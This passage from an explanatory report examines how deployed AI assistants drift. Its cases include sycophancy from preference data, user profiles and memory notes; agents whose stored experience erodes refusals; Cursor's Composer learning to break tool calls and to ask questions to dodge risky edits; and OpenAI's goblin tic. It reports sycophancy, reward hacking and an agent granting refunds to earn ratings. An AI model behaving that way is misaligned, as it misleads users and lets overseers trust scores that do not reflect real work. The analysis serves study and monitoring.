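The theory also suggests correcting this by subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing responses. In the first bakery example with β = 1, a penalty of 1 would restore agreement to 20%. The provider would need software that reliably recognises agreement with a false belief, which is difficult when the agreement is only implied. A model could also learn to exploit the software's mistakes, much as the booking assistant got round its filter.

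### From preference data to user profiles

Preference data is less biased than this account might suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human choices between responses. They separated cases where the user deserved agreement from those where the user needed correcting, because confirming a correct answer isn't sycophancy.

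In Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which was collected in five countries. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. The Chatbot Arena figure fits the conjecture about people judging answers to their own requests, although the collections also differ in their annotators, instructions and subjects. Training on such data could make a model worse at telling people they have behaved badly without making it less accurate about facts.

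The researchers also trained a model, though not on these collections. They used Llama 3.2 3B, which is even smaller than the model in the 2024 experiment, with another language model as the judge. They chose 20 values likely to encourage flattery, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for each. Under the instructions for social harmony, the judge was to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained towards the opposite values. The gap grew steadily, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 2.95 at the end. Values chosen at random moved the model in both directions, so the result shows that careless instructions can cause drift, but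 not that they usually do.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the largest effect without training the models. They placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the user's message and tested 14 models. Inappropriate agreement increased in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. When a long conversation separated the user's own profile from the message, the effect shrank to between 2 and 4 points. The users and their profiles were synthetic, so these figures measure how sensitive the models are to profiles, not how often assistants agree inappropriately in real use.

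### Learning without new weights

A memory system writes such notes automatically. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, with five models. For each of 598 questions on science, medicine and morality, they generated a conversation in which a simulated user expressed a misconception. The memory system stored notes on the conversation, and the model then received them with the question. The researchers counted how often a model that had answered correctly without notes switched to the wrong answer the user favoured.

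On the moral questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 switched in 5.7% of cases when it could read the whole earlier conversation, compared with 18.1% with Zep's notes, 34.3% with MemOS's and 41.2% with Mem0's. The increase was much smaller on the science and medical questions, from 1.1% with the whole conversation to between 2.6% and 3.7% with notes. Mem0's notes on the moral conversations averaged only 47 tokens, or about two sentences.

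The problem seems to be what the systems store. Mem0 mostly recorded the user's opinions and left out the assistant's objections, so it made almost no difference whether the assistant had supported or criticised the misconception. When the user admitted the mistake, the rate under Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Replacing the notes with a summary of both sides of the conversation reduced it from 41.0% to 12.8%, without hurting performance on a separate test of recall. Adding a warning that the notes might contain misconceptions reduced it only to 26.5%. The effect is much larger than the one Bhattacharjee and colleagues found, probably because every stored conversation was about the question that followed, whereas in ordinary use most memories are unrelated to the question.

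Memory can also make an assistant refuse fewer harmful requests. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" for harmful changes in agents (assistants that carry out tasks using tools) that improve themselves through experience. They had a programming agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through software problems for three rounds and store the strategies it found. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4% with the stored strategies in its context. The share of requests for which it successfully produced harmful code rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%. Qwen3-Coder-480B is much larger than Llama-3-8B, so small model size can't explain every result of this kind.

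In another test, Shao and colleagues ran a customer-service agent through 100 rounds with simulated customers and gave it the same ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was steady until round 60, when its safety score dropped sharply. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and afterwards it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings. With only ten test requests, one changed answer moves the score by ten points, so the exact size of the drop means little. But because they tested regularly, the researchers knew which ten rounds of the log to read. In a broader set of such cases, instructing agents to treat memories as references and not as rules reduced unsafe behaviour only from 71.8% to 51.4%.

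Harmless experience can have a similar effect. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents with fixed weights store lessons from ordinary tasks in a simulated household. Every 20 steps, they tested the agents on a separate set of hazardous tasks. For all seven models, the share of hazardous tasks that the agent carried out rose early and never returned to its starting level. In one example, an agent was asked to pour water on an alarm clock and switch it on. The agent had stored advice to concentrate on the main goal and to locate an object before using it. That advice is sensible for most chores, but it doesn't cover when to refuse a task.

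Longer prompts can themselves affect a model, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control that replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful web-browsing tasks that each agent carried out.

| Model | Before storing experience | With stored experience | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
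| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Claude's rise of five tasks could be chance on its own, but every model showed a rise, and the control stayed close to the starting level. Retrieving more notes at a time made the agents less safe. Storing examples of refusals limited the unsafe behaviour, but the agents then did worse on harmless tasks.

### One version number, many assistants

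Zhao and colleagues write an agent's output as

$$y = \pi_\theta([x; M(x)])$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, x is the request, M(x) is whatever the memory system retrieves for that request, and the brackets mean that the model receives the two together. A snapshot, a fixed model version with its own identifier, settles θ. It doesn't settle M, which differs between users and changes as they keep talking to the assistant.

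Two people who ask the same snapshot whether to open a bakery can therefore get systematically different advice, as when a stored remark softened the reply in the earlier example. A record of past successes could matter just as much. An assistant that has stored many successfully completed plans might draft the lease without first warning about the rent. Each user's assistant may also drift from month to month while the version number stays the same. Targeted behaviour learned in training has a similar result, since a model with a single set of weights can respond differently to different people depending on cues in their messages.

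Restoring last month's weights does not remove the memories stored since then, so the customer-service agent would probably go on giving refunds until someone deleted the memory of the refund that earned it a high rating. Tests on blank accounts also miss changes in behaviour caused by memories, so a provider could repeat its tests with a fixed set of stored memories, including some from users who hold mistaken beliefs. To reproduce a user's complaint, its engineers would need both the version number and the memories the model received that day.

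## Cursor's Composer, retrained on user reactions every few hours

Composer is a model that writes and edits code inside Cursor, a programming tool. It is the clearest public example of an assistant that a company continually retrains on the reactions of real users, in this case working programmers. Cursor described the system in March 2026. SpaceX has since bought the company for $60 billion, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. The tool became Grok Build on 30 November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Composer has kept its name.

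### The Tab model

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, which gives Cursor a great deal of data on which suggestions people accept and reject.

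They wanted Tab to show nothing when a suggestion would probably be unwelcome. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward for a suggestion is positive only when p, the chance that the user accepts it, is above 25%. This limits how cautious the model should become, because a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has a higher expected reward than making no suggestion.

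The method also needs fresh data from the version that Cursor is about to update, so Cursor had to release each checkpoint before it could collect data for the next one. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the total number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the benefit came from Tab showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

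### The five-hour cycle

Composer takes on larger jobs, such as finding a bug, running commands and editing several files. Its training cycle starts with a checkpoint already serving users. The Cursor app records how people react to each response, usually within an hour of an edit. Cursor gathers billions of tokens from these exchanges, turns the reactions into reward signals and calculates how to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through its regression suites and deploys it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours.

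Cursor has published little about the rewards. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about a response, but he wouldn't go into detail.

Jackson and colleagues train on live use because simulating a computer is much easier than simulating a person. Cassano added that a model can sometimes tell when it is in a simulation and behave differently. But live training only works on a model that is already good, since people stop using a bad one and no longer provide feedback. Cursor therefore trains Composer in simulated sessions first. The live signal is also noisier. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, but a real user's request gives Cursor only one attempt to learn from, so each live update needs a large batch of data.

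The main regression suite is CursorBench, described in the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Its tasks come from Cursor engineers' own coding sessions. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code but has a description of only 390 characters, so the model has to work out much of what the engineer wanted. Other tests cover ambiguous requests, interruptions, code quality and questions the model should answer without editing code. For each evaluation during training, Cursor runs a pinned copy of its production software so that changes in the harness aren't mistaken for changes in the model. Jackson and colleagues don't say which of these other tests each five-hourly checkpoint has to pass, or how large a drop counts as significant.

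### What the A/B test measured

Cursor A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5 behind Auto, the setting that chooses a model for the user. The measure of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response latency fell by 10.3%.

Scoring well on these measures is harder than getting a thumbs-up, because they partly depend on what people do with the work, but they still leave out a lot. An edit may stay in the code because it is good or because nobody has read it carefully. Someone who gives up and fixes the code by hand sends no dissatisfied message. Faster responses are welcome if the model does the same work, but less so if it has stopped checking its own code. Cursor also didn't publish the number of users, the length of the trial or the margins of error, so outsiders can't judge how reliable the smaller changes are.

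The share of edits that users keep can rise while the assistant becomes less useful. Suppose a model makes 100 edits and users keep 80. A new version stops attempting the 20 riskiest, half of which users would have kept. Users now keep 70 out of 80, so the share rises from 80% to 87.5%, but they have ten fewer useful edits. Composer developed a roughly similar fault.

### Two faults in the reward

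Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, short instructions in a fixed format that the harness carries out. If the format is wrong, the call fails. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data, which probably looked like ordinary data cleaning. Composer then learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

This happened because broken calls were discarded from the training data. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a proper attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so training makes proper attempts at such tasks less likely. Nothing makes broken calls less likely, and since the probabilities must add up to 1, broken calls become more common on the tasks where the model is weakest. Cursor fixed the fault by including broken calls as negative examples.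 If a broken call also gets −1, a proper attempt at −0.6 is the better choice. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer broke the calls "deliberately", but the rewards are enough to produce this behaviour without any intention.

The other fault was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits. A question is often the right response, since a programmer who writes "clean up the login code" might want better variable names or a complete redesign. But part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so a response that asked a question instead contained no edit to penalise. The share of responses containing edits began to fall steeply.

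With a reward like Tab's, the fall would have stopped at some point. Cursor says the incentive never reversed because of a "particular quirk" in its reward function, but has not said what the quirk was. A reward could behave this way if, for example, it scored each edit against the average edit and gave questions zero. Suppose edits come in three equally common kinds that succeed 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. The average is 70%, so the riskiest kind scores below zero and training replaces those edits with questions. The average of the remaining edits is then 80%, so the 70% kind scores below zero too. Each time the model gives up one kind of edit, the average rises and the next riskiest kind scores below zero, until only the safest is left.

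Cursor caught this fault by monitoring the percentage of responses that contained edits, and changed the reward function to stabilise that percentage. More obvious measures could have missed the fault. The survival rate of edits might have risen, as in the example above, and a model that only asked questions would have scored perfectly on a test for over-eager editing. The edit rate was useful because neither a high nor a low value is good in itself, so a sharp move in either direction is a reason to investigate. Through similar monitoring during the training of Composer 2, Cursor found that the model had started to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use the terminal for everything.

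### How far real users expose a bad reward

Models trained on a reward often find ways to earn it without doing what its designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues accept that live training makes this more likely, because the model can exploit every part of the production system. But they argue that hacks are also more likely to be caught. Cheating in a simulation just raises the model's score, while in live training they say each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report", because real users have work to finish and are less forgiving.

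This is convincing for faults that people notice quickly and dislike. If Composer writes code that won't run, the programmer finds out within minutes and undoes the edit or complains. Live use also removes any tricks that work only in a simulated environment.

Neither of Cursor's own examples fits the argument very well, though. Cursor was discarding the broken tool calls, so users' annoyance with them couldn't affect the training. The reward favoured the clarifying questions, and Cursor discovered the problem because it was tracking the edit rate. Users' reactions may have contained the evidence in both cases, but someone at Cursor still had to find it and correct the reward. Jackson and colleagues are right that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, but both faults arose because it didn't.

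The argument fails altogether for faults that users like. The simulated users described earlier gave high ratings to a model that encouraged their bad habits, and a real programmer may enjoy hearing that a clumsy design is elegant. Someone in a hurry may be happy with a fix that hides an error message but leaves its cause in place.

It also fails for faults that users can't see. Suppose Composer writes a login page that works but lets an attacker read the customer database. The programmer tries the page and keeps the code, so Composer is rewarded. If an attacker finds the hole eight months later, Cursor could have shipped more than a thousand further checkpoints by then. Simulated training has an advantage here because engineers can attack the finished page themselves and penalise the model for the hole.

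Cursor expects some of this to improve as agents take on longer tasks. Users will then respond less often, but they will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. But each judgement must then cover a very long series of actions. When it introduced Composer 2.5, Cursor said it was increasingly difficult to work out which actions deserve the credit, with some sessions running to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

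### Small losses that add up

In the March post, the purpose of the regression suites is to catch an update that is worse than the previous version. As with GPT-4o's successive updates, this comparison can miss gradual drift, and at Cursor's pace the drift could build up within days. Suppose Composer completes some type of task 80% of the time, and each new checkpoint is 1% worse at it than the last, in relative terms. After n checkpoints, the success rate is

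$$80\% \times 0.99^n$$

The table follows the decline at Cursor's fastest pace of one checkpoint every five hours.

| Checkpoints | Days | Success rate | Change from previous checkpoint | Change from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 79.2% | −0.8 points | −0.8 points |
| 10 | 2.1 | 72.4% | −0.7 points | −7.6 points |
| 25 | 5.2 | 62.2% | −0.6 points | −17.8 points |
| 50 | 10.4 | 48.4% | −0.5 points | −31.6 points |

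After about ten days, the model has kept only about 60% of its original success rate, although no single update lowered that rate by even one percentage point. With most test suites, such a small drop would be hard to distinguish from chance. Engineers who block any checkpoint that scores five points below the previous one will never block any of these. They will block the seventh, after 35 hours, if they compare each checkpoint with the original instead.

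Real updates wouldn't be this regular. If each one moved the success rate up or down by 1% at random, then after 50 updates the rate would typically be about 7% from where it started. A flaw in the reward is more dangerous because it keeps pushing behaviour in the same direction, as it did with Composer's edit rate.

A provider that updates this often therefore needs a fixed reference version, a stored snapshot that it tests alongside every new checkpoint. It can replace the reference occasionally, but it should do so deliberately and record how far the model has moved. A chart of past results can also reveal some drift, and a chart of the edit rate presumably helped Cursor see the slide. But a chart of live use also reflects changes in what people ask for. Cursor could separate these from changes in the model by leaving a small random group of users on the reference version for a few weeks.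 The March post doesn't mention testing against a fixed reference or keeping users on one.

Engineers also need to rerun the reference version whenever they change the tests. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on the CursorBench of March 2026 but 52.2% on a later edition with harder tasks, according to Cursor's *Composer* page. Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on the harder edition, a gain of 11 points over Composer 2 on the same tasks. Comparing it with Composer 2's old score would show a gain of only about two points.

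A test that has leaked into the training data is unreliable even when there is a reference version to compare against. Cursor discloses in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that training accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's code. This gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, so Cursor left that result out.

### What Cursor's users can see

Cursor ships the retrained checkpoints behind Auto, where it is hard to find out even which model answered. In *Show which model handled each step when using Auto mode*, a request on Cursor's forum, Jose_E_Carrillo asked for the model's name beside each response, partly to investigate answers that seemed worse than the day before. Someone, apparently from staff, replied that there was no way to see the exact model. Another user pointed out that Cursor stores the name in a database on the user's computer. But in June 2026,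 someone replied to Maksym, in *ACP*, that the usage dashboard intentionally shows the model that ran. Users of GitHub's Copilot assistant can hover over a response to see which model its automatic mode chose (GitHub, 2025).

Even a user who finds the model's name learns only that "composer-2.5" answered. None of these replies mentions an identifier for individual checkpoints, so answers from different checkpoints could carry the same name. Staff advise people who want predictable behaviour to choose a named model instead of Auto, but Jackson and colleagues don't say whether choosing Composer by name gives them a frozen checkpoint.

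Users who suspect a change therefore have to rely on Cursor to investigate. In *Which models are behind Cursor Auto mode?*, another forum thread, a customer reported that Auto had stopped using Anthropic's Opus for difficult tasks a few weeks earlier. Staff said that the pool of models changes over time and is not publicly listed. They could neither confirm nor deny the change, and asked for the IDs of specific requests so that colleagues could check the logs. Customers who have turned on Privacy Mode may not be able to get those IDs.

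Cursor is more open about named releases. It announced Composer 2.5 as the new default and told users they could still select Composer 2. But in *Setting model to composer 2 in automations always fall back*, a user found that an automated task set to Composer 2 switched to 2.5 on saving. Staff reproduced the problem and explained that the system silently rewrote the choice because Cursor was phasing out the older model. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) recorded that Cursor removed its documentation for Composer 1.5 and Composer 2 on 8 July 2026.

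Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 the same day. Cursor and SpaceX's AI unit had trained it together on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how developers work with agents. Grok 4.5 therefore also learned from users, but through a named release instead of a stream of checkpoints. In December 2026, Cursor's page on Composer still linked to the March post, with a summary saying that the company uses real user interactions to ship an improved checkpoint several times a day. Cursor has also been exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. Each could drift in its own way and would need its own reference version.

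It is harder to say how many other providers train on live feedback nearly this often. In the post on Tab, Cursor's researchers wrote that such frequent releases were unusual and that most providers released new models every few months. In April 2025, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help train one update of GPT-4o. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies computing infrastructure for Composer's training, told Sequoia Capital that his company helps many customers with reinforcement learning, but he didn't name any others that train on their users' live reactions. Cassano recommended that companies train their own models if they generate a lot of tokens and have a product to optimise.

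## How the word "goblin" spread through OpenAI's models

Cursor's engineers noticed that Composer was asking too many clarifying questions because they already tracked how many responses contained edits, but OpenAI was not tracking how often its models mentioned goblins. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors more and more often, and the company did not work out why until the following spring. *Where the goblins came from*, published by OpenAI on 29 April 2026, gives an unusually detailed account of how the company traced the behaviour to one reward signal.

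### A count that alarmed nobody

After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines these as recurrent expressions or patterns only weakly tied to what a conversation needs. A safety researcher had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked for both to be included in the check. It found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

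A rise of 175% means the word appeared 2.75 times as often, but OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate. If one reply in 10,000 had mentioned a goblin before the rise, fewer than three in 10,000 would have afterwards, and most users would never have seen one. OpenAI did not find the level especially alarming. It also acknowledges that the increase may have begun before GPT-5.1, in which case the total rise was larger.

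The next big increase came with GPT-5.4. On the forum Hacker News, a user called pants2 complained in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* of seeing the word in almost every conversation. In one chat it had appeared three times in four messages, including in "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". People who post about the word have probably seen it more often than most users, so the complaint is weak evidence of the overall rate. But it does show that the model used the word as a metaphor for any kind of hidden trouble.

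### Splitting the traffic

This time OpenAI broke the mentions down by the personality that users had selected. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Its share of the mentions was therefore about 27 times its share of the traffic (66.7 / 2.5). The other 97.5% of responses produced only 33.3% of the mentions, so the rate under Nerdy, compared with the rate everywhere else, was

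$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

times as high.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "goblin" appeared 78 times per 10,000 Nerdy responses and once per 10,000 other responses, and that the average over all traffic was about 2.9. An engineer who looked only at that average would see that a rare word had become somewhat more common, but not where to look for the cause. Two versions of a model differ in many ways, whereas only the system prompt, the people who choose the personality and the training behind it are particular to Nerdy. If the models had picked up the word from a fashion on the internet, it should have been spread more evenly between Nerdy and other responses.

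Averages similarly hid the harm to 2% of users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. OpenAI's problem was easier to detect because its users had sorted themselves into groups by choosing a setting.

But the split left several explanations open. The Nerdy prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", which might lead it to use the word "goblin" a few times without any special training. People who choose a personality called Nerdy may also talk more about fantasy games.

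### From the setting to the reward

OpenAI suspected the training that teaches its models to follow personality instructions. With help from Codex, staff collected outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and compared them with outputs for the same task that contained neither. Because both outputs answer the same request, the comparison rules out the fantasy-game explanation. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out immediately. It scored the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

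That figure counts datasets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was. If mentioning goblins had no effect on the reward, outputs that mentioned them would still score higher in about half of the datasets. OpenAI didn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favour. Twenty-one tosses of a fair coin give 16 or more heads only about 1.3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the 1.3% slightly overstates the evidence against it, because OpenAI singled out this signal after looking at others.

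Training rewarded playfulness, and mentioning goblins is an easy way to sound playful, so it rewarded those mentions too, though nobody had intended it to. Even a slight preference matters when training applies it over and over.

### How the habit left its setting

A third of the "goblin" mentions came from conversations without the Nerdy personality, although OpenAI had applied the reward only with it. To see whether the habit was transferring, staff tracked mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. As the rate rose with the prompt, it rose by nearly the same proportion without it. To illustrate with invented numbers, if mentions rose from 8 to 80 per 10,000 responses with the prompt, they rose from about 0.1 to 1 without it. The second rise is tiny, but it affects nearly all of the traffic. The same weights produce both kinds of response, so training under one prompt can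 change what the model writes under another.

OpenAI also describes a loop that can strengthen such a habit:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain "goblin".
3. The model uses the word more often in its rollouts, the responses it writes during training.
4. OpenAI uses some rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes still more likely to write "goblin".

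At the fourth step, the goblins that began as a by-product of a reward for style become part of the text that the model learns to copy. Someone selecting good examples has little reason to reject a correct, readable answer because it mentions a goblin. If the example then goes into the training data without the Nerdy prompt, the model learns the word as part of its ordinary way of talking. OpenAI doesn't say whether its examples had lost their prompts, but even a small share of playful examples could make goblins much more common in the training data. Suppose playful rollouts make up 5% of the examples and one in five mentions a goblin, compared with one in 1,000 of the rest. Then about 1.1% of the examples contain a goblin, 11 times the ordinary rate.

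When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some independent evidence on the spread. Inspired by OpenAI's account, they fine-tuned two small open models to say "goblin" under one system prompt and tested them under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B used the word in 56.0% of responses under that prompt and 39.4% under the others. A model trained under a prompt called Playful Mentor used the word mostly under that prompt, with a gap of 61.9 percentage points between it and the others. They argue, partly from the models' internal states, that a habit spreads further when the training prompt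 leaves the model close to its default character.

This seems to count against OpenAI's explanation, because the Nerdy prompt asks for a very distinctive character. But Zhao and colleagues also found that the average gap shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8 when they first taught the goblin habit with no system prompt and then taught it again under other prompts. At OpenAI, recycled rollouts could have had the same effect as that first stage. Once goblins were in the ordinary fine-tuning data, further Nerdy training would have spread them more easily. That is a conjecture, and the experiment used much smaller models that learned the habit from examples, without a reward.

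They also tested a remedy that penalises the model during training if its responses under the default prompt change from what they were before. Goblin use under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while under the training prompt it stayed high, at 61.0%. A provider might be able to use a similar penalty to stop the Nerdy personality's use of "goblin" from spreading to users who haven't chosen that personality.

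### GPT-5.5 and a ban on pigeons

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. Goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped when the personality was retired, because most of them had come from it.

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so these changes came too late to affect it. It launched without a Nerdy option but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. This is strong evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy personality's prompt.

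Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex immediately noticed the model's references to goblins, so OpenAI added a line to the Codex system prompt forbidding talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*, which quotes Ars Technica, the ban appears twice in the prompt, which is more than 3,500 words long.

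An instruction like this makes the model less likely to mention goblins in Codex but doesn't change its weights, so a deployer who builds on GPT-5.5 without the instruction gets the full habit. OpenAI published a command for starting Codex with the ban removed. It gave no figures on how well the ban works, and instructions don't always override training completely. In another test by Zhao and colleagues, a model they had fine-tuned to accept harmful requests still accepted 26.2% of them when its system prompt told it to refuse.

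### Users found the ban first

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. It also published the code for the command-line version of Codex, including the ban, on the software-sharing site GitHub, where people soon spotted the odd instruction. Willison (2026) quoted it on his blog on 28 April. Wired reported on it the same day, according to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*. OpenAI published its explanation the next day, about five months after it had first counted uses of "goblin".

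After the sycophancy incident of 2025, OpenAI promised to explain the known limitations of even subtle updates. Overusing the word "goblin" is a minor limitation, but the company knew about it, and many users learned of the workaround before they heard of the problem. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would report misaligned behaviour sooner, even before fully explaining or fixing it (Pearl, 2026, *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'*), but this commitment might not cover a verbal tic.

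Before the explanation appeared, outsiders could confirm the rise but not its cause. Arena, which lets the public compare models, posted a chart of creature words in its own traffic, where no instruction suppressed them. The blog post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of single-question tests. GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins when asked ten times what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. Asked for a creature beginning with G, it said "giraffe" all ten times through the API, and in five tries in the ChatGPT app it named a gorilla, a giraffe or a gecko. The author took this as evidence against the idea that training on human feedback had caused the goblins. The blogger Scott Alexander had guessed that a few human raters liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their taste. He was right to suspect a reward, although as far as anyone can tell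 it did not come from the raters.

These tests asked about creatures, but the habit was to use creatures as metaphors for other things. The tests were also small. If 1% of suitable replies contain a goblin, a tester has about a 10% chance of seeing one in ten replies (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and needs about 300 replies for a 95% chance. One commenter asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour, then told it the goblins were welcome, and saw goblins and tiny hats every other turn.

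The evidence about the reward signal is in OpenAI's training records, which outsiders can't inspect. The company didn't publish how strongly the reward favoured the word "goblin", or the results of an otherwise identical training run without that reward. It also changed the reward and the data together, so even if a later model didn't use the word, that wouldn't show which change had worked.

### Looking for habits nobody suspects

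A capability test would not have caught the spread of "goblin", because calling a bug a gremlin doesn't affect how well a program runs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) reports scores of 82.7% for GPT-5.5 and 75.1% for GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work.

Safety checks look for faults that someone has already described. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that before release, staff took recent conversations with GPT-5.4, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply in each, and used software to label the new replies for disallowed content and deception. These replies would also be well suited to counting words, but someone would first have to think of counting "goblin".

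OpenAI has measured a version of this difficulty in its monitor for misbehaving coding agents, which rates each case from 0 to 4. Staff removed one known type of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions and reran it. Of the cases it had rated 3, it still rated 95% at 2 or above, but fewer than half at 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they would have missed many of these.

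For vocabulary, at least, engineers can find changes without knowing which words to look for by comparing how often two versions of a model use every word. But if they compare 50,000 words and flag any change that chance would produce one time in a thousand, they should expect about 50 false alarms even if nothing has changed. Wu and colleagues recommend finding candidate words in one sample and testing them in another. This would eliminate nearly all of those 50 and, given enough text, keep a word whose use had nearly tripled. They also advise adjusting for length, since longer replies have more room for any word.

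Someone must then read the remaining examples, because a count doesn't show whether a word like "frog" is a tic or is relevant to the answer. This method would also miss habits that don't involve unusual words. For example, a model that had become slightly more willing to praise bad business plans could do so using common words like "great" and "idea".

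## Claude Code in spring 2026, when the model had not changed

The goblin habit in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came from training, so every copy of the model had it in its weights. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had become forgetful and careless, but nobody had retrained the models. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around them. The changes also affected Claude Cowork, a related product, and the Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents. They did not affect developers who called the same models directly through the API.

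### Less effort by default

Claude Code sends a reasoning-effort level with each request. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default to high. Some users then found that the model thought so long that the interface seemed frozen and their allowance ran out quickly. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks. On 4 March the company made medium the default.

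Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium. That might mean medium suited them, or just that few people change a default. After more complaints, Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April, calling it "the wrong tradeoff".

The tests worked in this case and showed a small loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much its users would mind. A larger regression suite would not have corrected that judgement.

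The reversal also took longer than the postmortem implies. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the 7 April update restored high effort for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who paid through the API or a cloud provider. The entry does not mention subscribers on the individual Pro and Max plans. Anthropic restored high effort for them on 22 April, although the postmortem describes all three issues as resolved by 20 April.

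Medium effort isn't necessarily a downgrade on every model. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists medium as the default for that later model, and each model behaves differently at the same effort level.

### Reasoning that vanished after a break

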